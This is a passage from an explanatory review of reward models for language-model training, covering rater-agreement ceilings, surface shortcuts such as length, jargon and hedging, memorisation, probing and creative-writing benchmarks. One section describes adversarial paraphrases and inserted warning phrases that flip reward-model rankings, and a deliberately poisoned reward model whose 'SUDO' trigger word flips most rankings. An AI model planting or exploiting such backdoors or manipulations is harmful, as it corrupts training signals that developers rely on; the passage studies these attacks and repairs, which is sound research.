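Agreement of 65% therefore allows an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 65% to 77%. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% on Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, which puts the ceiling between 63% and 75%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 73% for general instructions, which puts it between 73% and 84%, so a model with 74% accuracy on general instructions could be close to the ceiling or ten points below it.

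Adding a third rater to every pair would not narrow the range, because the chance that all three agree also depends only on the average of d². A fourth rater would narrow it. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, four raters would split two to two on 22.5% of pairs if raters overall were either unanimous or evenly divided on each pair, but on only 13.5% if raters were equally likely to disagree on every pair.

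Some papers skip this step and assume an answer when calculating a ceiling. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel plans, assumes that raters are equally unreliable on every item and converts 71.7% agreement on a three-way choice into a ceiling of 83.9%. For a two-way choice, the same formula gives the upper end of the range above.

Small panels can also make a ceiling look higher than it is. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' votes on AI-generated graphics, the majority in panels of five averages 74.1% of the vote. It would average 68.75% even if the five voted by coin toss, because five tosses always produce a majority. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) proposes splitting each item's raters into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one group and scoring models against the other. If a model still beats the ceiling, the paper treats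 this as a sign of leaked labels, a ceiling set too low or mismatched scoring, rather than superhuman judgement.

### Careless raters and divided ones

Suppose everyone prefers the plain answer to the technical one, but each rater clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. Two raters then agree on 82% of their votes, and a reward model can score at most 90%. The figures would be the same if every rater were careful and 10% of them preferred the technical answer. A model that always picks the plain answer scores 90% either way, but in the first case it gives everyone the answer they prefer and misses 10% only because of voting errors, while in the second it gives one person in ten the wrong answer.

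Clearer instructions, better tools and more raters per pair help reduce careless mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried three ways of having people clean the same kind of preference data. When labellers saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model's average score over several benchmarks rose from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had guidelines for each request, search engines and AI assistants, it rose to 74.2. Most of those benchmarks have right answers, so we would expect scores to rise when labellers catch more errors.

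*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that randomly reversing some of the training labels made little difference to reward models' accuracy. Unlike a preference that doctors share, random mistakes partly cancel out across many similar pairs.

When raters disagree because their tastes differ, adding more raters only measures the split more precisely. Predicting what a particular user wants requires information about that user. A simple way to distinguish differences of taste from careless rating would be to show raters the same pairs again some weeks later. Careless raters would often contradict themselves, while those with a settled preference would mostly repeat their choice.

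Some evidence suggests that carelessness explains only part of the disagreement between raters. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements per pair, Wang and colleagues found that raters gave opposite verdicts on overall quality for 45.6% of pairs but were fully consistent on harmlessness for 87.1%. General carelessness would probably have affected both, although many of the pairs may have had no difference in harm to disagree about.

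High agreement among labellers doesn't guarantee that users are happy. If every labeller imagines that a patient is asking about paracetamol, they will all choose the plain answer. Their agreement and the highest score a reward model can get will both be 100%, but doctors will still get an answer that doesn't suit them. That maximum score applies only to predicting the hired labellers, who may be more alike than the people who use the chatbot.

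### Everyday questions and the 70% limit

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on votes from LMArena, a website where users ask their own questions and compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers kept 10,794 comparisons about creative or everyday matters that did not call for technical accuracy. Two annotators checked 50 of these and found both answers acceptable in over 92%.

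The project's benchmark, Daily-Bench, is a set of 522 such questions for ranking chatbots. The researchers also use the name for their accuracy results, which come from two separate sets of 980 and 793 votes. They tested seven reward models on both sets:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Everyday subjective questions (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
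| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0% | 62.3% |

Reward models' scores spanned 25 points on RewardBench 2 but less than 9 on everyday questions, where the weakest model on RewardBench 2 beat three of the others. No model passed 70%, which Jia and colleagues connect to earlier reports that human raters agree 70–80% of the time. They conclude that preferences on subjective tasks follow "an approximate 70:30 ratio".

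These numbers are inconsistent if the 70:30 ratio applies to every pair. A 70:30 split would limit accuracy to 70%, but two raters would then agree only 58% of the time. Agreement of 70% would allow accuracy of up to 82%, and agreement of 80% would allow up to 89%. Agreement and maximum accuracy can both be 70% only if raters are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%. In that case, most everyday questions have no majority preference.

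Each pair has only one vote, so the votes can't show which view is right. The best model may also be well below the highest possible score. Even the claim that it stays below 70% is uncertain, because it scored 69.4% on the set of 793 votes, where sampling error alone is about three points either way.

Other results suggest that part of the limit came from the models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* includes a test made of votes from the same website, on all kinds of questions. Older reward models mostly scored 59–64% on it, but Skywork's best 2025 model reached 79.8%. Under the formula above, that score is possible if two voters would agree on at least 68% of pairs. If the public data Skywork trained on included some of the test votes, that could explain the score instead. The test also includes questions with right answers, so its ceiling is probably higher than the one for matters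 of taste.

Jia and colleagues have better evidence that the missing information is about the user. They had GPT-4o write reasons why someone might prefer each response in a pair. When they gave GPT-4.1 the reasons for the response the user had chosen, it picked that response 95.7% of the time on the larger test set. When they gave it the reasons for the other response, it picked that one 89.3% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on such reasons scored 97.0% and 97.5% on these two measures. The same base model scored 64.6% when trained on the votes alone.

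These figures overstate how much knowing a real user's preferences would help, because GPT-4o had read both responses and its reasons could reveal the answer. They do show that most pairs can support either label. Stated preferences also had a large effect on rankings. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first of twelve chatbots and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last when the stated preference was for detailed analysis, and the two swapped places when it was for concise answers.

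### From pairs to the best of several

The two columns of the table use different scales. The everyday questions have two responses each, while most of RewardBench 2 has four, and the right one has to beat three rivals at once. If a reward model wins each comparison 70% of the time and the three results are independent, it picks the right response with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

The estimated accuracy for picking the best of N responses is the pairwise accuracy raised to the power N − 1, so 70% on pairs would become 34% on sets of four.

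Treating the three comparisons as independent, however, underestimates accuracy on sets of four. A model that guesses at random picks the right response 25% of the time, but multiplying its 50% pairwise accuracy across three comparisons gives only 12.5%. The comparisons all use the right response's score, so if that score is high enough to exceed one wrong response's score, it will probably exceed the others too. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width, pairwise accuracy of 70% corresponds to about 47% on sets of four.

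Results from Wang and colleagues fit this second estimate well. On one set of helpfulness questions, their diffusion reward model chose the best of two responses 80.0% of the time and the best of three 68.2% of the time. For three responses, the independence assumption predicts 64.0% and the bell curves predict 68.7%. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, includes a stricter task, in which the reward model must put a whole set of reports in the right order. With four reports, a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of being right.

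The same bell-curve calculation can put the table's scores on a common scale by converting 59.0% and 84.1% on sets of four to roughly 79% and 93% on pairs. The conversion is rough because RewardBench 2 averages six subjects and scores Ties differently, but it reduces the spread from 25 points to about 14. The spread on everyday questions was just under 9 points, so much of the narrowing that Jia and colleagues observed may come from the scoring.

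Malik and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because both tests are scored on pairs. Fourteen of their reward models scored between 76.2% and 89.3% on the original RewardBench but only between 59.5% and 63.5% on votes from the arena website. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the arena votes was 0.89 across all 17 models they tested, but about 0.46 without the three weakest models.

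## Surface features that reward models learn in place of reasons

A reward model can rank a preference pair correctly without having learned why people preferred one answer. Suppose labellers compare two answers about paracetamol, and the one most of them pick is also the one with bullet points. A model that has learned to favour bullet points will also score that answer higher. A feature like this, which correlates with preference in the training data but isn't a reason for it, is called a *shortcut*.

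### Why the training loss favours shortcuts

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a Skywork dataset that many open reward models train on. When one response used list formatting and the other didn't, labellers had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. Imagine a reward model that knows nothing about a response except whether it contains a list, and adds w points if it does. The Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs is lowest when the predicted share equals the actual share:

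sigmoid(w) = 0.655, so w = log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

The average loss falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.644. The drop is the same whether people like lists, lists tend to appear in better-organised answers, or stronger language models write more lists.

A real reward model sees the whole text. If it could judge everything that people based their choices on, the list would add nothing to its predictions, and with enough data w would shrink to zero. A model keeps using shortcuts when the real reason is hard to compute or missing from the data. For example, measuring length is much easier than checking a dose, which takes medical knowledge. If accurate answers tend to be longer, length remains useful to a model that is bad at checking doses.

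A reward model can't compute the reason for a preference when that reason depends on context the model can't see. In the same sample, when only one response used technical jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time. Perhaps some of those prompts suited an expert and others didn't. A model that can't distinguish these prompts fits the labels best by adding about 0.18 to the score of every response that uses jargon.

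*DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, stock phrases and markers of confidence among the usual shortcuts. Another is compliance, meaning the response does what the user asked instead of refusing.

Test sets also contain surface cues. *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches text for features that predict a label, found that an apologetic refusal always identified the preferred response in the safety section of RewardBench 2. In the section on staying focused on the question, length and formatting mostly predicted rejection, so a reward model could score higher there just by penalizing long answers.

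### Length, jargon and confidence

Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated single features by having a language model rewrite responses so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed roughly the same. For each feature, they collected judgments on 100 pairs of responses from three people per pair and from four reward models trained on the Skywork data. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across the five features, stronger features went with slightly lower human preference (a correlation of −0.12) and clearly higher model preference (+0.36). Lists were an exception, with the models choosing the list version 89.5% of the time and people choosing it about as often.

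The human majority is a reasonable standard for vagueness, since few people want a vague answer. It is a weaker standard for jargon, since a term that would annoy most people might suit a specialist. For example, one rewritten answer about exercise mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis", which might suit a cardiologist.

To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which the originally preferred response beats the rejected one, rewritten to contain more jargon, padding and so on. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 17.1 points for jargon, with almost no change on RewardBench. But the remedy has the same weakness, because these pairs teach the model that jargon is bad whoever is asking. For lists, where the models had matched people quite well, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

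Newer reward models can also overcorrect for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. For each school maths problem, the models scored a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 180 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). The oldest model, built on DeBERTa, was no better than chance at picking the correct answer when the lengths were similar, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes scoring the wrong answer above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have taught the models to prefer short answers instead.

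Hedging lowered scores too. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated without hedging. This could matter for the paracetamol question, where a careful answer has to say that the safe dose depends on the person.

Fein and colleagues tried removing such biases from inside the model. A reward model turns each response into a vector h and computes the score from it. They averaged the vectors of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p that stands for length. They then took that direction out of every vector before scoring:

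h_new = h − (p · h) p

This narrowed the gap between concise and padded answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the directions for stated confidence had mixed results. In one Skywork model, it roughly doubled the correlation between the confidence label that scored higher and whether the answer was right, from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because that model already tended to score confident labels higher when the answer was right.

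Correcting one shortcut can also shift a model's reliance to others, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). It cites earlier work in which two ways of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers preferred the longer answer. Labellers sometimes choose an answer because of its length, and a global correction removes the effect of length in those cases too.

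Reward models were also sensitive to the style of particular language models, a bias that a simple fix did not correct. For every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested, scores had a positive or negative correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 with how typical a text was of some individual language model.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated which preferences a reward model gets right from general rules and which it has to memorise. They used two datasets in which people judged replies to their own messages, so no labeller had to imagine who was asking. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated replies from 21 language models from 1 to 100, which gave 57,900 preference pairs. In the English part of Community Alignment, about 770 people in India and the United States picked the best reply from sets of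 four, all generated by Llama 3.3 70B, which gave 137,000 pairs.

For each dataset, the researchers trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. They split the data by user, so a model that hadn't seen one of a person's pairs hadn't seen any of them and couldn't pick up that person's taste from the rest. The *counterfactual memorisation* of a pair is

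average P(correct) when the pair was in training − average P(correct) when it was held out

where P(correct) is the probability the model gives to the choice the person actually made. Suppose that is 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.40 otherwise. The difference is 0.55, and the model gets the pair right only because it has seen it. If the figures are 0.95 and 0.93, the difference is 0.02 and general rules are enough. A pair at 0.30 both times has a difference of zero, although the model never learns it, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

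They then described each response with 84 features, including its length, its politeness and whether it refused, and added what the datasets recorded about users and language models. A small neural network used the differences between the two responses to predict how the reward models would do. On PRISM, it explained 52% of the variation in held-out performance and 39% in memorisation, which is a lot for mostly simple features.

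*Much of the memorisation was of easy pairs.* In PRISM, reward models did better on pairs they had trained on when the person's two ratings were further apart, but on held-out pairs the size of the gap made little difference except at the extremes. Ideally, a model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only close or controversial ones. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the model's two scores widens, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Widening that gap from 1 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05.

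For PRISM, however, the researchers had included the gap in users' ratings in the training loss, which may have produced part of this pattern. Community Alignment had no such ratings, so they estimated the gap from cases where several people had judged the same replies. The estimated gap was again the strongest predictor of training performance, which is better evidence for the pattern.

*The models also learned how the datasets were made.* In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each reply. Nobody gave the reward models this information, so they must have inferred it from the replies' style. This shortcut works well because users liked some language models' replies more than others'. But when a user preferred a reply from a generally unpopular model, the reward models did much worse unless they had trained on that pair.

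In Community Alignment, one model wrote every reply, and the important feature was which group a user belonged to. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education and had to memorise their choices. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics, but nearly all of its members had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had aimed at people with less education. The researchers conclude that the models were memorising an artefact of recruitment. But almost everyone in the second wave belonged to this group, so the data can't reliably separate the effect of recruitment from a difference in what these people wanted. If their preferences did differ, the reward models were failing these users.

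*Simple cues were over-applied to new pairs.* Length and complexity affected the models' predictions more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models could usually predict a preference for the longer reply without having seen the pair, but often had to memorise pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. Similarly, they tended to predict that people would prefer compliance, and had to memorise the pairs where people had preferred a refusal. A second analysis, in which software identified the features, found a similar pattern for PRISM. The most heavily memorised pairs were those where the user had preferred a very brief reply, sometimes a single word. A patient who only wants to know the dose of paracetamol would have this kind of preference.

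In the same analysis, pairs with replies that took sides on controversial political topics tended to get middling results whether or not the models had trained on them. Verhoeven and colleagues link these pairs to disagreement between users, where another person could reasonably have preferred the other reply.

The study used small reward models, with 1 billion parameters, and trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and adjusts a small add-on, here about 2% of the total. Earlier work suggests that LoRA reduces memorisation, so full training might produce more of it. On the other hand, the study used three passes through the data in order to observe memorisation, although one pass gave the best accuracy on new pairs. A reduced rerun on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but this is weak evidence about models above 10 billion. With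 only five held-out runs per pair, the individual estimates are noisy. The results are also associations, and showing that length itself causes a prediction would require changing only the length.

### What the model encodes and what it scores

A reward model may represent qualities of an answer that don't affect the score. In a standard scalar model, the score is r = h · W, where h is the model's internal representation of the answer and W is a fixed list of weights. Suppose h has just two numbers, 3 for accuracy and 2 for how technical the answer is, and the weights are 1 and 0. The score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, and it stays at 3 however technical the answer gets.

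Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a test called MRMBench to find out what h contains. They froze the reward model, took h for each response and trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a human label from it. The labels cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each label has two levels in the easy version of the test, such as "basic" and "expert", and three in the hard version.

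A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. The underlying chat model, used as a baseline, scored 75.2% and 62.0%. Much of the information therefore seems to come from the chat model, with preference training adding four or five points. No reward model did well on all six qualities.

The results on complexity, which matters most for telling a doctor's answer from a patient's, are harder to interpret. Five reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored 90.9% on the easy version. This would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the probes always predicted it. On the hard version, the Llama-based reward model reached 59.6% and the chat model 56.1%, which is only modest evidence that finer distinctions are present.

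A successful probe shows that information is available to the reward model, but not that it affects the score. Huo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that it does. They trained ten reward models on different amounts of data, used each to train a language model, and found that probe accuracy on each quality correlated above 0.8 with the language model's win rate on that quality. But more data could have improved both probe accuracy and win rate. A more direct test is to remove a direction from h and see whether the rankings change, as Fein and colleagues did for length.

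Another approach is to give the model such features as explicit inputs. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added measures of length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt to a small DeBERTa model. Its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data rose from 72% to 83%, with toxicity helping most. That would suggest the model had been missing information available in the text. But the 63% agreement between raters cited for that data implies an accuracy ceiling of about 75%, so either that agreement figure doesn't apply to this test or something in the set-up revealed the labels.

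### Rankings that flip after small edits

If a score rests on surface features, rewording an answer can change its rank without changing its meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) applied many kinds of rewording to RewardBench and found large drops in accuracy, even for natural changes such as paraphrase. More adversarial changes often pushed accuracy below chance. The order of the reward models also changed, so a model's place on the original leaderboard partly reflected the test's wording.

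*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for paraphrases that would flip a reward model's ranking of two responses. A program calculates which words in each response affect the score most, GPT-4o rewrites the text at those points while trying to keep the meaning, and the process repeats until the ranking flips, up to 15 times. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, this flipped 41.0% of the pairs that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model had ranked correctly. Everyday rewording would presumably flip fewer, since this method deliberately searches for flips.

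A cruder edit adds a stock warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. Trying five such pairs of phrases flipped 36.0% of the model's correct rankings. On a set of factual questions, it flipped 85.0%, but the model had ranked only 28.4% of those answer pairs correctly before the edits.

The study also includes a model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned by tampering with 10% of its training examples. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt flips 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness data. This result shows the risk of downloading reward models from unknown sources, but it doesn't measure how stable an ordinary reward model is.

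The researchers tried two ways to repair the flips without retraining the reward model. Both use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's internal numbers as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Steering* suppresses the 200 features that the edits activate most. *Residual correction* learns a weight for every feature and adds the weighted sum to the score. The table gives results on the harmlessness data.

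| Reward model | Edit | Correct rankings flipped | Flips repaired by steering | Flips repaired by residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | Searched paraphrase | 41.0% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | Added phrases | 36.0% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Poisoned 7B | Searched paraphrase | 30.7% | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| Poisoned 7B | Added phrases | 26.6% | 50.4% | 92.0% |
| Poisoned 7B | Trigger word | 92.5% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

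The remedies work well when an edit is easy to spot. Residual correction repaired 68.7% of the Skywork model's flips even when the added phrases were new to it. Paraphrases are much harder to correct. When Claude wrote them instead of GPT-4o, both remedies repaired only 17.8% of the flips. In a control on the poisoned model, steering with 200 randomly chosen features repaired 34.8% of the paraphrase flips, compared with 35.4% for the selected "unstable" features, so the selection made almost no difference.

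Both methods can also cause errors on unedited text. Steering lowered the Skywork model's RewardBench 2 score from 87.0% to about 81%. Residual correction left the score roughly unchanged, but the version trained on paraphrases misranked 6.2% of the original harmlessness pairs that the model had ranked correctly. At those rates, it fixes more rankings than it breaks only if flipped paraphrases make up more than about 23% of the pairs it is used on, because 0.23 × 20.5 ≈ 0.77 × 6.2.

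## Judging writing when no answer is correct

A request for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator has no right answer, yet readers prefer some poems to others. Two public tests measure how well reward models predict such preferences, and their results conflict. On one, most models do only slightly better than chance, while on the other, small models trained for the task agree with readers 78% of the time.

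### Pairs without mistakes

Ying, Li and colleagues built the first test, WritingPreferenceBench, for *Beyond Correctness* (2026). It has 1,200 pairs of answers in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres that include poetry, fiction, advertising and office documents. Two creative-writing teachers drafted the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them, and 20 language models wrote five answers to each. Software removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored answers from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative and fit to publish, 2 means competent but predictable, and 1 means formulaic.

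A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large gap in length, seemed to explain the preference. The first condition is weak, because two of three annotators choosing between two answers must agree unless someone calls a tie. The second is more selective. Preferred English answers averaged 2.9 and rejected ones 1.6, so a typical pair contains one publishable answer and one that is formulaic or predictable. Choosing between them should be easier than choosing between two good stories.

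The pairs were less closely matched in length than the paper's term "length-matched" suggests. Preferred English answers averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790.

The scoring guide is also hidden context, because the reward models had only the request and the answers. The guide gives "a competent product manual" as an example of work that deserves a 2, and product manuals are one of the benchmark's categories. The annotators had separate criteria for functional documents, such as a clear purpose and a conventional format, which may have corrected for this. Still, someone who needs a manual may well want the competent, predictable one.

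### A headline result that did not replicate

The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% across the two languages, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The best generative reward model scored 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that current reward models mostly detect errors and that judging style may require written reasoning.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
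| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The table doesn't really support the second conclusion. Only one of the three generative models did very well. The others scored between 50% and 63%, and RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, matched the better of them in English. The paper calls the scalar models' average statistically indistinguishable from chance, but 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far above chance. The average also includes AceMath-7B, which Nvidia built to judge maths solutions.

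Two of the English rows appear to contain a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model have identical scores in seven of the eight genres, the same average and the same standard deviation. Their scores differ by a point in the eighth genre, so their averages should differ slightly. Dropping either row would raise the scalar average only to about 53.5%, so the problem mainly affects what we know about those two models.

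There is stronger reason to doubt the 81.8%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs. Its result for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is 57.4%, close to the original 56.8%, so a general difference in method is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper's own judge, which writes a checklist before deciding, scored highest at 63.2%.

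The cause of the 22-point gap is unclear. One possible cause is the order of the answers, since swapping it changed this model's accuracy by 12 points on a different test. If the original evaluation usually put the preferred answer in the favoured position, the score would be too high, but this is a guess. The January 2026 version of the paper still has the 81.8% and the repeated row, and the website for *Beyond Correctness* also gives 81.8%, but the paper's discussion gives 62.5% as the accuracy of the top bilingual reward model. Until someone reproduces the higher figure, 60% to 63% is a safer estimate of what the best reward models achieve on the English pairs.

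Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varies by genre. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But these percentages imply that the model judged only 2 of 11 poetry pairs and 8 of 13 role-playing pairs correctly. Eleven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 2 to 9 about one time in 15, and many of the scores come from samples this small.

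The larger genres give better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.2% of roughly 170 Chinese fiction pairs, but on only 44.9% of roughly 120 Chinese promotional pairs. Some judges also scored too far below 50% to have been guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% across all 600 Chinese pairs, so it must have consistently favoured something that the annotators marked down.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

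*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models on 263 of these pairs, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. It also recorded how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times.

A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair. If s is the share of pairs on which a judge contradicts itself and a is its accuracy on the rest, then

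overall accuracy = 0.5 · s + a · (1 − s)

The last column of the table solves this for a, assuming that the judge always picked one of the answers.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Contradicted itself | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
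| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash preferred the same response in both orders on only 38% of pairs. It agreed with the annotators on 72% of those, but they were probably the easier pairs, so 72% overstates what it would score without the order effect. Kimi-K2.6's preferences hardly depended on order, but they matched the annotators' only slightly more often than chance. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results would help with judges like DeepSeek-V4-Flash but not with judges like Kimi-K2.6.

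Chen and colleagues also gave the judges written criteria. GPT-5.2 gained 4.6 points, but six of the other seven set-ups did slightly worse and one didn't change. If the judges' main problem had been a lack of criteria for good writing, these should have helped more. The test predates the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't show whether they have the same difficulty.

### Votes from Reddit

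*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt. The researchers kept a pair only if the winner had a clear lead in votes and was posted later, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

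A Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters and a generative model that answered only "A" or "B" both reached 78% accuracy after training on these pairs. The best judge not trained on them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, while small open models scored around 60%. The generative model's accuracy fell to 72% when it was trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

Careful filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Reward models trained on much larger datasets levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times, and at 70% without the length balancing. In the second case, the model had mostly learned to score the longer story higher.

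Votes on Reddit are an imperfect measure of quality, because a story can also do well by suiting the forum's habits. The March 2026 version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for readable features that predict the votes. A simple model using these features was right 61.2% of the time. The strongest features included introspection, emotional resonance and shifts in tone, so at least part of what voters rewarded was recognisably literary. The votes still reflect the taste of one forum, on a site whose users skew male, educated and middle-aged.

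### Why the two tests disagree

Training on the same kind of data explains only some of the difference, because two judges without such training also did worse on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs than on LitBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on LitBench and 49.3% on the English pairs, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.0% and 56.6%. Something about WritingPreferenceBench's pairs or their labels must make it harder.

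One difference is that people wrote the LitBench stories and language models wrote the others, and Fein, Russo and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best reward model to find the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the high-scoring story only 56.4% of the time, though a pair with such different scores should have been easier to judge than an ordinary one. In the 2025 version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

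However, the raters changed along with the stories. The crowd workers may have had different tastes from the Reddit voters. They may also have disagreed among themselves, which would have limited how accurate any scorer could be.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *EnGRICH* when they tested six public reward models on LitBench and on WQ-Arena, a set of expert judgements on mostly AI-written text. All six scored higher on LitBench, by 3 to 11 points. The two benchmarks again differ in both writers and raters, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

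The total of many votes is also easier to predict than one person's opinion, because unusual tastes partly cancel out. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 voters on an arena website. The correlation between a voter's own ranking and the overall ranking averaged only 0.04 with a Bradley-Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess. Such a large difference for the same voters suggests that much of the apparent disagreement came from the method, perhaps because each person had cast too few votes. Even 0.43 is modest, though. A reward model that predicts Reddit's favourite story 78% of the time could be much worse at predicting which story a given reader would enjoy.

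Length may contribute as well. LitBench balances length, while the preferred answers in WritingPreferenceBench tend to be longer, so a reward model trained to discount length would be at a disadvantage on the latter. This might account for some of the scalar models' low scores, but nobody seems to have tested it on these pairs.

### Whether written reasoning helps

The results on reasoning conflict partly because developers train judges to reason in different ways. The LitBench judge learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which scored only 70.2% on LitBench. Models like RM-R1 instead learn mainly from whether their final verdict matches the label. With only two possible verdicts, a judge whose reasoning is nonsense will still be right about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning.

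Li and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the content of the reasoning too. They had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people. From these critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's own critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the critique's score is

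q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

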